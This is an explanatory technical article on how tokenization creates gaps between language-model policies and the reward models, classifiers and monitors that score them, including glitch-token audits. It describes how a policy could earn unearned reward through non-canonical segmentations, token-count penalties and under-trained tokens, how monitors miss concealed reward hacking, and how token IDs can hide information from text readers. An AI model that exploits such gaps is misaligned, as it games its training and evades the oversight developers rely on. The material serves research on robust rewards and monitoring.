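# Tokenization as a weak point in AI rewards, classifiers and monitors

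## Tokens, text, and where rewards and monitors read them

Tokenization converts text into tokens, the numbered units that a language model processes. A token is often a word or part of a word. The model takes in a sequence of tokens, computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, and repeats. Users see only text because a program called a tokenizer converts their prompt into numbers and the model's numbers back into text.

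In the later stages of training, developers score the model's answers and adjust the model towards the ones that scored well. Other systems then monitor the finished model for harmful requests or signs of misbehaviour. Many of these scoring and monitoring systems take in the text itself, or split it into tokens differently, so they do not always process the same tokens the model produced. A model in training might exploit this difference to get reward it has not earned, and a safety filter might misclassify a passage because of how it is split.

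Evidence on tokenization weaknesses comes from three situations that are easy to confuse. An outsider may feed a system odd input, a researcher may deliberately train a model to attack a scorer, or a model may find an exploit during ordinary training without anyone steering it there. The first two can show that a weakness exists, but not whether ordinary training would find it.

### Byte-pair encoding

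Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE) to split text into tokens. *LLBPE* (2026), a paper on faster tokenizers, divides BPE into a training phase, which runs once, and an encoding phase, which runs on each new text. Training starts with single characters as tokens. The algorithm counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, adds the merge to an ordered list, and repeats.

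An example corpus has six words: "The hen The other The hen". The starting vocabulary is the seven characters T, h, e, n, o, t and r, and merges may not cross a space.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | Corpus afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + e | 6 | he | T·he  he·n  T·he  o·t·he·r  T·he  he·n |
| 2 | T + he | 3 | The | The  he·n  The  o·t·he·r  The  he·n |
| 3 | he + n | 2 | hen | The  hen  The  o·t·he·r  The  hen |

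If the loop stops there, the vocabulary has ten tokens. Each token's ID is its place in order of arrival, counting from zero, so T is 0, n is 3, he is 7, The is 8 and hen is 9. Real vocabularies come from running the same loop for far longer. *LLBPE* reports 50,257 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 100,256 for GPT-4. Real vocabularies also usually start from bytes, the 256 values in which computers store text, so that they can represent any input.

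The corpus does not contain the word "Then", but the tokenizer can still encode it. It splits the word into T, h, e, n and applies the merges in the order it learned them, however common each pair is in the new text. Merge 1 gives T, he, n. Merge 2 gives The, n. Merge 3 needs he followed by n, but he is already part of The, so no more merges apply. The output is 8, 3, the IDs for The and n. *Supernova* (2025), a paper on efficient language models, describes a decoder that looks up the bytes behind each ID, joins them and converts the result to characters. Here that joins The and n into "Then".

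### One string, several segmentations

The IDs 0, 9 stand for T and hen, and they decode to "Then" as well. "The" is a single token, 8, but T and he (0, 7) also spell it, and so do T, h and e (0, 1, 2). A segmentation is a way of cutting a string into tokens from the vocabulary. This vocabulary of ten tokens allows four segmentations of "Then". As Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Broken Tokens?*, the number of segmentations grows exponentially with the length of the text, so it is enormous for a real paragraph and a real vocabulary.

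The tokenizer itself only ever produces one of them. It applies its merges in a fixed order, so each string has exactly one output, a property that *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) builds into its formal definition of BPE. That output is the canonical segmentation, and every other valid one is non-canonical. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, put this in notation. Write enc for the encoder and dec for the decoder. A token sequence s is a valid tokenization of a string σ if dec(s) = σ, and the canonical one is enc(σ). It follows that a trip from text to tokens and back always returns the text:

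dec(enc(σ)) = σ

Decoding a token sequence s and then re-encoding it, enc(dec(s)), returns s only if s was canonical. In the toy vocabulary, the sequence 0, 7 decodes to "The", which encodes to 8.

Language models train on canonical sequences, but they can still produce non-canonical ones, because they pick tokens one at a time and may give some probability to "T" where the tokenizer would have used "The". Chatzi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, translate a sentence about a Brazilian river into German many times. Two of the runs produced the same German sentence, character for character, but one used 26 tokens and the other 28 because they split "südöstlichen" and "Brasilien" differently.

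### Why a token's meaning has to come from data

A token ID is only an index. The number 8 has no inherent connection to 7, or to the letters T, h and e. The model therefore first replaces each ID with an embedding, a list of numbers that acts as coordinates in a space with many dimensions. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), mentions lists of 768 or 1,024 numbers. In a trained model, tokens with similar meanings tend to have embeddings near each other. In the textbook's illustration, "sweet" is close to "honey" and "juice" and further away from "soup".

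The model learns these coordinates, along with everything else, by predicting the next token in an enormous amount of text. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, including some of the embeddings, so that the right token would have been more likely. If "difficult" and "hard" both often appear near "decision" and "steep hill", their embeddings become more similar. Spelling plays no direct part in this. The embedding of "The" is not built from the embeddings of "T" and "he", so any connection between them also has to come from the data.

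Developers fix the vocabulary before they train the model, so a token can be in the vocabulary but hardly appear in the training text. It still has an ID and an embedding, and the model can still receive or produce it, but the model has had few chances to learn a useful embedding for it. Such a token is usually called an under-trained token or a glitch token.

### One step of reinforcement learning

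A language model is first trained to predict text. Later, reinforcement learning trains it using scores, and the model being trained is called the policy. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) defines each token as an action and the state as the prompt plus all the tokens so far. The reward is zero at every step until the policy emits the special token that ends the response, at which point the whole response receives one score.

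A popular recipe for using that score is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt and a scorer gives each one a reward r. The procedure then compares each response with its group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The result, A, is the advantage. If four responses score 1, 1, 3 and 3, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. The update makes the tokens in the two higher-scoring responses more likely and those in the other two less likely. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

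Credit goes to the token IDs that the policy produced. If a high-scoring response opened with "T" and "he", the update makes "T" followed by "he" more likely. It probably makes "The" a little less likely, since the probabilities of all possible tokens at that position add up to one. This happens whether or not the odd segmentation affected the score.

### Scorers, filters and monitors

For mathematics or code, a program can often check the answer. For qualities such as helpfulness, developers commonly use a reward model, which is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. People choose between pairs of responses, and training pushes the reward model to give the preferred response the higher score. The standard version assumes that the chance of a person preferring response 1 to response 2 is

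σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, not the string σ above. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance. In Lambert's code, the reward model takes token IDs as input and computes the score from its internal state at the last token.

An LLM judge does a similar job with less preparation. A developer prompts a general language model with the response and grading instructions, and the model outputs a verdict. Lambert reports that judges tend to do worse than purpose-built reward models on benchmarks for this task.

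A safety classifier, such as Llama Guard or WildGuard, labels text as allowed or harmful. Chat services use these classifiers to intercept prompts and responses. A reasoning monitor is a person or model that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. A related kind of monitor grades responses. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) prompts such a monitor for a whole-number score from 0 to 10, where 0 means a straightforward attempt at the task and higher scores mean the response more strongly manipulates its own evaluation.

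That prompt describes reward hacking, which means gaining a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a language model that writes long explanations because its reward model associates length with quality. It adds that most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree, under a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the reward itself from bugs in the environment that let an agent skip the challenge, but says the boundary is fuzzy. A reward model's overrating of some odd token would be a flaw in the reward. Lambert lists repeating rare tokens that happen to raise the score as one behaviour of over-trained policies, but as an illustration rather than a report from a particular training run.

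Monitors also miss hacks for reasons unrelated to tokens. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes implicit reward hacking, where a model takes a shortcut but writes a plausible chain of reasoning that conceals it. A monitor could process every character of that reasoning correctly and still miss the shortcut, so a missed hack alone is weak evidence of a tokenization problem.

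### One response on its way through the pipeline

Suppose the policy begins its response with the word "The" and happens to write it as the tokens T and he, which have IDs 0 and 7 in the toy vocabulary.

| Stage | What it reads | What it receives for "The" |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, choosing its next token | Token IDs | 0, 7 |
| Length cap or length penalty set in tokens | Token count | 2 (the canonical segmentation would give 1) |
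| Program that checks the answer | Text | "The" |
| Reward model | Token IDs | 0, 7 if the training software passes the IDs along; otherwise a fresh encoding of "The" |
| LLM judge, safety classifier or reasoning monitor working from text | Text, which its own tokenizer then encodes | A fresh encoding of "The" |
| Human reader | Text | "The" |
| Update of the policy | Token IDs, and often the token count | 0, 7, unless the pipeline has re-encoded the text along the way |
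| Customer's bill, once the model is on sale | Token count | 2 |

The reward model's row depends most on engineering choices. Passing token IDs directly to the reward model only makes sense if it shares a vocabulary with the policy, because ID 7 would mean something else in another vocabulary. If they share one and the IDs are passed directly, the reward model has to score a kind of sequence that may have been rare in its training data. If the software decodes the IDs to text first, the unusual tokenization is lost before scoring, and both tokenizations of "The" earn the same reward.

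Token counts affect training in more than one way. Developers usput a hard limit on response length, and Lambert notes that reward models can give unpredictable scores to responses cut off at the limit. The remedy is to score only responses that reached their end token and penalise the rest. Token counts also affect the update itself, because standard GRPO averages over the tokens of each response and so gives each token in a short response more weight. In Lambert's worked example, a four-token and a seven-token response have equal advantages, but the gradient (the size of the push on the model) is 0.25 per token in the short one and 0.14 in the long one. Splitting the same text into tokens differently can therefore change what the policy learns, even if it doesn't change any score.

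### Three gaps between tokens and text

An exploit or an error could enter this pipeline at three points.

1. One text has many token sequences. A system that reads token IDs can respond differently to two sequences that are the same to anyone, or anything, that reads text.

2. Some tokens have no learned meaning, or very little. The policy, the reward model, the judge and the classifier may each have such tokens, and where their vocabularies or training data differ, the tokens will differ too. What a model outputs when it meets one is hard to predict.

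3. Token counts do not track content. Even canonical segmentation spends tokens unevenly: Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, whereas English tokens correspond fairly closely to words. A rule that charges, penalises or cuts off by the token will treat the same content differently depending on its language and on how the model happened to cut it.

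## What theory says about exploiting tokenization

A policy can exploit the difference between tokens and text if two token sequences for the same text receive different rewards, or if some texts turn into tokens that the scorer cannot score accurately. The opportunity to do so depends partly on how many token sequences can represent the same text.

### Counting segmentations

With a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and ab, the string "abab" has four segmentations: a·b·a·b (four tokens), ab·a·b (three), a·b·ab (three) and ab·ab (two).

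For longer strings it is easier to count segmentations than to list them. Let N(i) be the number of ways to segment the first i characters. Each of those ways ends in some token t of length |t|, and the part before t is itself a segmentation of the first i − |t| characters. So N(0) = 1, and

N(i) = the sum of N(i − |t|) over every token t that matches the end of the first i characters

For "abab", N(1) = 1, because only "a" fits. At the second character, both "b" and "ab" fit, so N(2) = N(1) + N(0) = 2. At the third, only "a" fits, so N(3) = N(2) = 2. At the fourth, "b" and "ab" fit again, so N(4) = N(3) + N(2) = 4. Each further "ab" doubles the count, so k copies of "ab" have 2ᵏ segmentations, and the number grows exponentially with length.

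A string of n characters has at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ segmentations, because there either is or isn't a cut between each pair of neighbouring characters. *Joint Optimization for Greedy Longest-match Tokenization* (2026) gives this maximum as 16 for the word "table". The actual number is usually lower, because a real vocabulary contains only some of the possible pieces.

*Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counted segmentations under the vocabulary of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and found 52 for the word "Tokens" and more than 10²⁶⁷ for the paper's own abstract. (Six letters should allow at most 32, but Llama 2's tokenizer presumably puts a space marker in front of the word, which makes seven symbols and raises the maximum to 64.) But the model gave nearly all of the probability for "Tokens" to the canonical segmentation, so most of these sequences would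 rarely appear in its output.

The argument about when they could pay has four steps. It is reasoning, and each step makes a prediction that experiments can test.

### Step 1: a scorer that reads only text

If a scorer receives only decoded text, the reward for a token sequence s is f(dec(s)) for some function f. Two sequences that decode to the same text therefore earn the same reward, even if f is flawed, for example because it overrates long answers.

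If GRPO samples a group made up of the four segmentations of a correct "abab", all four receive a reward of 1. Each then has an advantage of zero, so the group has no effect on the policy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes DAPO, a GRPO variant that replaces groups with identical rewards for this reason.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes every evaluator as a lossy compression that gives many different behaviours the same score. In its example, a valid proof and a fabricated one may score alike, which is dangerous because the difference matters. Decoding is also a lossy compression, but no reader cares about the difference it removes, between "The" as one token and as the pair "T" and "he".

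Re-segmenting can still affect the reward indirectly, because the policy continues from the tokens it has already written. An odd segmentation early in a response can change the words that come later, and the new words may score differently. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026) also proves, for a simplified model, that equal rewards do not guarantee equal training updates.

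### Step 2: a score that counts tokens

Many developers add a length penalty to the reward to get shorter answers. In the simplest version, given in *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a correct response of |o| tokens earns 1 − γ|o| and an incorrect one earns 0, where γ is a small constant. With γ = 0.01, the four segmentations of "abab" no longer all earn the same reward.

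| Segmentation | Tokens | Reward from text alone | Reward with penalty | GRPO advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a·b·a·b | 4 | 1 | 0.96 | −1.41 |
| ab·a·b | 3 | 1 | 0.97 | 0 |
| a·b·ab | 3 | 1 | 0.97 | 0 |
| ab·ab | 2 | 1 | 0.98 | +1.41 |

The values in the last column are large even though the penalty is only a hundredth of a point. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and here only segmentation varies, so the division turns a tiny difference in reward into a large advantage. In a mixed group with rewards of 0.96, 0.98, 0 and 0, the two correct responses get advantages of 0.98 and 1.02, so segmentation hardly matters. The pressure on segmentation is therefore strongest on prompts that the policy already answers correctly every time.

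This pressure may not lead to unusual segmentations. If the tokenizer has learned to merge a and b, then ab·ab is the canonical segmentation, and the penalty pushes the policy towards what the tokenizer would have produced anyway. The policy can gain from a different segmentation only where the canonical one is not the shortest. This happens because byte-pair encoding applies its merges in a fixed order and does not search for the shortest result. Geh and colleagues report that Google's Gemma tokenizer splits "tongueless" into tong, uel and ess, although tongue and less are both in the vocabulary. A policy that writes tongue and less instead saves one token.

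Other length rules are steeper. The TRL library, which many developers use for this kind of training, includes a penalty that applies only near the length limit. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives an example with a limit of 100 tokens and a margin of 20. Responses of up to 80 tokens lose nothing, and the penalty then grows evenly to a full point at 100. A response of 90 tokens loses 0.5, but the same text split into 88 tokens would lose only 0.4. The function takes the response's token IDs as input, so it counts the tokens the policy generated, however they divide the text.

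Companies that sell model output by the token can have the opposite incentive, because they earn more from a longer segmentation of the same text. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) prove that only a price proportional to the number of characters removes the incentive to misreport. In their model, the value of an answer to the customer depends only on the string, as in step 1, but the payment depends on the tokens, as in step 2.

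### Step 3: a scorer that reads token IDs

If a reward model receives the policy's token IDs directly, it computes f(s) instead of f(dec(s)) and can give two segmentations of the same text different scores. An unfamiliar, non-canonical sequence could score higher or lower than the canonical one. With 10²⁶⁷ candidate segmentations for a paragraph, some would very probably score higher, although a policy samples only a minute fraction of them.

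Many pipelines also contain a term that depends on token IDs even when the scorer reads only text. To stop the policy from drifting too far, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a frozen earlier copy of the model, called the reference. Another page of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives the total reward for a response as

r = R − β · Σ log(π(token) / π_ref(token))

where R is the scorer's reward, the sum runs over the tokens of the response, π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference give to each token, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over responses, the sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

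This term mostly works against exploitation. A policy that maximised the objective perfectly would give each sequence a probability proportional to π_ref(s) · e^(R(s)/β). For two segmentations s₁ and s₂ of the same text, that means

odds under the policy = odds under the reference × e^((R(s₁) − R(s₂))/β)

If the scorer reads only text, the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1, and the odds are the same as under the reference policy. The penalty of 0.01 per token changes the odds, as the word "tongueless" shows. Geh and colleagues found that Gemma already gives the word's shorter, non-canonical segmentation a slightly higher probability than the canonical one, 0.518 against 0.474. With β = 0.01, saving one token multiplies the odds by 2.7 and raises the shorter version's share of the two from about 52% to 75%. With β = 0.001, it multiplies the odds by about 22,000. So when the KL penalty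 is weak, a very small reward difference can almost entirely determine which segmentation the policy uses, at least if the policy optimises perfectly, which real ones do not.

Token IDs can carry information that the text does not, because the text alone does not reveal which token sequence produced it (*Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, 2025). Re-encoding the text removes that information.

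### Step 4: text that the scorer's tokenizer handles badly

A scorer that reads text still has to split it into tokens with its own tokenizer. The policy doesn't control that split, but it can write text that encodes to under-trained tokens, or to combinations of ordinary tokens that the scorer never saw in training. The scores for such text are unreliable. If a score is too high, the policy gets reward it didn't earn, and decoding its output to text and re-encoding it doesn't prevent this.

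Exploiting tokenization is a special case of a general problem. Wang and colleagues define the proxy gap as the true value of a response minus the reward it receives. They argue that strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where high scores no longer indicate quality. An output can be rare because of its tokens, but also because of its topic, format or writing style, so an overrated odd text does not show that tokenization caused the error. To show that, an experimenter would have to hold the text fixed and change only the tokens, or trace the error to particular tokens.

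Someone who reads the responses would probably notice the odd text, but a policy that changes only its segmentation produces text that looks completely normal.

### Unhackable rewards

The best-known formal treatment of exploitable rewards is Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π under one reward function, and J₂(π) the same under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

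J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ measures what the developer wants, and J₂ measures what the scorer rewards. The two are unhackable if no policy change that increases J₂ decreases J₁.

Their illustration is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A scorer that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would not. A scorer that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as each policy either always cleans a given room or never does. It becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, and another cleans the attic 50% of the time and the kitchen always. The scorer ranks the first higher, 0.6 to 0.5, but the owner prefers the second, 1.5 to 0.6.

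Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens if the set of policies is rich enough, which roughly means that it includes every small adjustment to some policy's action probabilities. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two such sums both vary across policies and rank them differently, some adjustment to a policy raises one sum and lowers the other. The result still holds when only nearly optimal policies are considered. Skalse and colleagues call unhackability "a very strong condition". *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later derived the theorem from a more general theory.

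A length penalty measured in tokens fails the condition. Suppose the developer cares only about correct text. Policy A always writes "abab" correctly, as four single-letter tokens, and earns 0.96. Policy B writes it as two tokens, ab·ab, but gives a wrong answer 1% of the time, so it earns 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.97. Policy B scores higher despite being less accurate, and would do so for any error rate up to about 2%. If policy B made no errors, the pair would not count as an instance of hacking, because the definition requires policy B's true value to be strictly lower than policy A's, and the two would be equal. Re-segmentation by itself earns undeserved reward without making the answers worse, and the harm comes when the policy gives up accuracy to use fewer tokens.

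The theorem gives no reason to single out tokenization. Nearly every practical scorer is hackable in this sense, including one that reads only text, so closing every gap between tokens and text would still leave a hackable reward. The theorem also does not strictly cover a real language model, which has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible token sequences and so cannot make every small adjustment independently. The definition also counts any badly ranked pair of policies, even ones that training would never reach, and in the paper's words, "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking".

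### Whether training would find these routes

Theory does not settle whether a policy will exploit tokenization. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, as optimisation against a flawed score gets stronger, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. The proof does not establish which flaw the policy will exploit or whether it will reach the turning point in a normal training run.

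Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy samples. If a segmentation that raises the reward comes up once in 10,000 responses and GRPO samples eight responses per prompt, it appears in about one group in 1,250, and the rest of the response has to score well too. There are also easier ways to raise the score. Deleting a 20-token sentence saves as many tokens as 20 separate one-token re-segmentations. When Peng and colleagues trained a small reasoning model with a plain length penalty, its average answer to grade-school mathematics problems shrank from 1,683 tokens to 421, and accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.1%. Unless the original answers were full of needlessly split words, most of that reduction must have come from writing less.

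However, non-canonical output is not always rare. Geh and colleagues let models generate text without a prompt and found that the share of fully canonical outputs fell as the outputs got longer. Most of the non-canonical outputs were not English, and many were code or text in languages that use Unicode characters. A policy that writes long programs may therefore sample non-canonical segmentations often enough for a token-sensitive reward to reinforce or suppress them.

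## Audits of vocabularies: tokens a model never learned

A scorer may misjudge a response because it contains tokens that were rare in the scorer's training data. Researchers can look for such tokens by checking a model's vocabulary one token at a time, without reinforcement learning. Most of these audits examine models that generate text, not reward models or classifiers, so their results apply to scorers only indirectly.

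### How tokens miss out on training

Developers usually build the tokenizer from a smaller body of text than the one they train the model on, and often from a different one. A string gets its own token if it is frequent in the tokenizer's text, even if it is rare in the model's.

Some of these strings are usernames. When users asked GPT-4 to repeat " davidjl", with a leading space, it answered "jndl" or "JDL". Willison explains in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that the string is a single token and may refer to a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum devoted to counting.

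A single document can create such tokens. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) examined StarCoder2, a code model whose tokenizer was built on public data. They traced several long under-trained tokens to one document that demonstrates long variable names in Java by repeating filler Latin. Others came from a file of Wordle solutions sorted by Swiss German dialect. Byte-pair encoding counts how often a pair of tokens occurs, but not in how many documents, so one repetitive file can add tokens that hardly appear anywhere else.

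Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, two fellows of the research programme SERI-MATS, discovered the problem by accident in January 2023 while clustering the token embeddings of GPT-2 and a similar open model, GPT-J. To see what each cluster was about, they looked up the token nearest its centre. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* describes how the same few strings kept turning up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan", with no apparent connection to the clusters. A follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, reports that these were the tokens closest to the centre of the entire vocabulary. GPT-3 shares that vocabulary with GPT-2, and it behaved erratically when a prompt contained these tokens. Many of them made its answers vary even at temperature 0, where the same prompt should always give the same answer.

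### Land and Bartolo's method

Land and Bartolo, who worked at the AI company Cohere, developed a largely automatic way to search any model with downloadable weights for tokens it never learned. The search has three stages.

Land and Bartolo begin by sorting the vocabulary. They decode each token to text and encode that text again. If the result is a different ID, the token is unreachable, meaning that the tokenizer never produces it from text. Some tokens cannot be decoded because they contain only part of a character. Land and Bartolo set both kinds aside because they are hard to put into a test prompt, and list control tokens separately.

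They then compute an indicator from the model's weights. Most models have two embeddings for each token, an input embedding for reading it and an output embedding for predicting it. Training on a piece of text only adjusts the input embeddings of tokens that occur in it. The other input embeddings change only through weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every step. The input embedding of an unused token therefore drifts towards zero, and its length (the norm of the vector) indicates how much training the token received.

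Some models, including GPT-2 and Gemma, use the same embedding for reading and predicting. The norm is then a poor guide, because every training step also makes the wrong next tokens less likely, and this changes their embeddings. Tokens that are never the right answer all get pushed in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo take some tokens that they know to be unused, such as placeholders, and average their embeddings to get a reference vector u. For every other token, with embedding e, they compute the cosine distance

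d = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. In a two-dimensional example with u = (0, −1), a token at (0.1, −0.9) has a distance of 0.006 and is a strong candidate for an under-trained token. A token at (0.8, 0.6) has a distance of 1.6 and has probably had plenty of training.

In the last stage, Land and Bartolo test the model's behaviour by prompting it to repeat each of the 2% of tokens with the most suspicious values. They use prompts for which a normal token would get a high probability, and count a token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% on every prompt.

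Land and Bartolo checked the method on OLMo, an open model whose developers shared counts of how often each token occurred in training. The indicators tracked these counts closely for both common and rare tokens. Of all 49,575 eligible tokens, 191 failed the behavioural test, and 175 of those were already on the 2% shortlist.

### What the audit found

Land and Bartolo confirmed under-trained tokens in every model they tested. The table shows some of their results, with the last column calculated from their counts.

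| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.62% |
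| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |

The counts are minimums, because only the shortlist went through the behavioural test. For Qwen1.5, 83% of the shortlist failed, so many more under-trained tokens probably fell just below the cutoff.

The first four rows support the explanation that the problem comes from training the tokenizer and the model on different data. GPT-J reused GPT-2's tokenizer but trained on different text, and it has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is one of them, although GPT-2 passes the test on that token. GPT-NeoX's developers built a new tokenizer on the model's own training dataset, and only 10 tokens failed. OLMo's developers reused that tokenizer with other training data, and 178 failed. The models differ in other ways too, so this is not a controlled experiment.

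The two Gemma models share a vocabulary, yet the smaller one has four times as many confirmed bad tokens. A list of bad tokens for one model is therefore only a rough guide to another, even if both use the same tokenizer. To find the tokens a reward model handles badly, a developer would have to audit the reward model itself.

Many of the confirmed tokens are leftover fragments. Byte-pair encoding keeps every intermediate token, even if later merges absorb nearly all of its occurrences. In the toy corpus "The hen The other The hen", the token "he" remains only inside "other". Without that word, later merges would have absorbed every "he" into "The" or "hen", and "he" would have stayed in the vocabulary without appearing in the tokenized corpus. Similarly, GPT-2's vocabulary contains " TheNitrome" because it was an intermediate step in building " TheNitromeFan".

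Partial characters arise in a similar way. UTF-8, the standard text encoding, stores many characters as two to four bytes, and merging bytes step by step can leave tokens that hold only some of a character's bytes.

Tokens are usually unreachable because of configuration errors or because developers added them by hand. In Cohere's Command R models, more than 1,400 emoji tokens were unreachable and clearly untrained. A scorer can receive such a token only if it takes the policy's token IDs directly, instead of encoding the text itself, and the policy produced that token.

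A strange or offensive token may be heavily trained rather than under-trained. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found clusters of ethically concerning vocabulary in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. It explains them as tokens that were apparently so common in the training text that they left a strong mark on the model's weights.

Closed models are harder to audit because outsiders cannot inspect the weights, so Land and Bartolo could only ask these models to repeat suspicious strings. Every pre-GPT-4o OpenAI model they tried mishandled many of the strings. Claude 2.1 failed on some, but the Claude 3 models, which appear to use a different tokenizer, failed on none of the same strings.

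### Searching by uncertainty

Land and Bartolo's indicators depend on what unused embeddings usually look like, so they could miss a troublesome token with an ordinary-looking embedding. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, search for signs of confusion in the model's output instead. They prompt the model to repeat a token t and measure the entropy of its prediction:

H(t) = −Σ p(v) · log p(v)

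where the sum runs over every token v that could come next. The entropy is 0 if the model is certain and about 4.6 if it spreads its probability evenly over 100 tokens.

To avoid measuring the entropy of every token, GlitchMiner moves through the vocabulary in small steps. It takes the 32 nearest neighbours of its current token in embedding space and estimates their entropies from the gradient, the direction in which entropy rises fastest. It tests the eight with the highest estimates, moves to the one with the highest actual entropy and repeats. A token counts as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it in response to each of the three test prompts.

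Wu and colleagues compared GlitchMiner with two earlier methods on ten models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi-3 and Mistral families. Within the first 2,000 candidates, GlitchMiner found an average of 980 glitch tokens, Land and Bartolo's method found 886, and GlitchHunter, which looks for clusters of embeddings, found 83. GlitchMiner's lead over Land and Bartolo's method was largest on the chat version of Llama 2 7B, where it found 532 tokens against 186. But Land and Bartolo's method did better in some cases. For example, it found 664 tokens in the first 1,000 candidates on Llama 3.1 8B, while GlitchMiner found 568. Embedding norms evidently catch many of the bad tokens, but not all.

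The totals depend heavily on the definition. Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 tokens in Llama 2 7B. Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, counted 4,743 in the chat version of the same model, or 15% of the tokens they tested. They used a single prompt and treated any unexpected answer as a failure, even if the right token had a substantial probability. Many of the tokens they counted probably received a fair amount of training.

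### Repairing tokens without changing the model

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses an even broader definition, under which a token is a glitch token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. In each of the ten models tested, including the recent Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, 12% to 20% of the vocabulary meets this definition. Between 15% and 29% of these glitch tokens fail only the counting test, so a model could understand such a token well and still fail.

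Some of the failures affect meaning, however. One model correctly described an icon library when asked about "fort awesome", but described a fort-building game when the name was written as the glitch token "fortawesome".

Deleting the merge rule that creates a glitch token leaves the text in smaller pieces, which can repair the token but also break longer ones that depend on the same merge. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also has to form it to build "Infrastructure", which works normally. When Tang and colleagues deleted the merge rules for all glitch tokens, about 40% of those tokens started to work, but so many normal ones broke that the share of glitch tokens rose from 11.9% to 12.7%.

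GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer alone and replaces only the ID of the glitch token, after encoding. The replacement is a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same text, which makes it a deliberate use of non-canonical segmentation. To choose one, the method ranks the possible sequences by a cheap estimate and tests the best eight, none of which may add more than eight tokens. Each candidate gets a score

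U = (failures fixed) / 12 − 2 · (successes broken) / (original successes) − 0.02 · (tokens added) / 8

where 12 is the number of test prompts. Suppose the model passes 6 of the 12 with the original token. A three-token replacement fixes 5 of the 6 failures, breaks 1 of the 6 successes and adds 2 tokens. Its score is 0.417 − 0.333 − 0.005 = 0.079, just above the required minimum of 0.05. A replacement also has to pass separate checks before GlitchPatch uses it.

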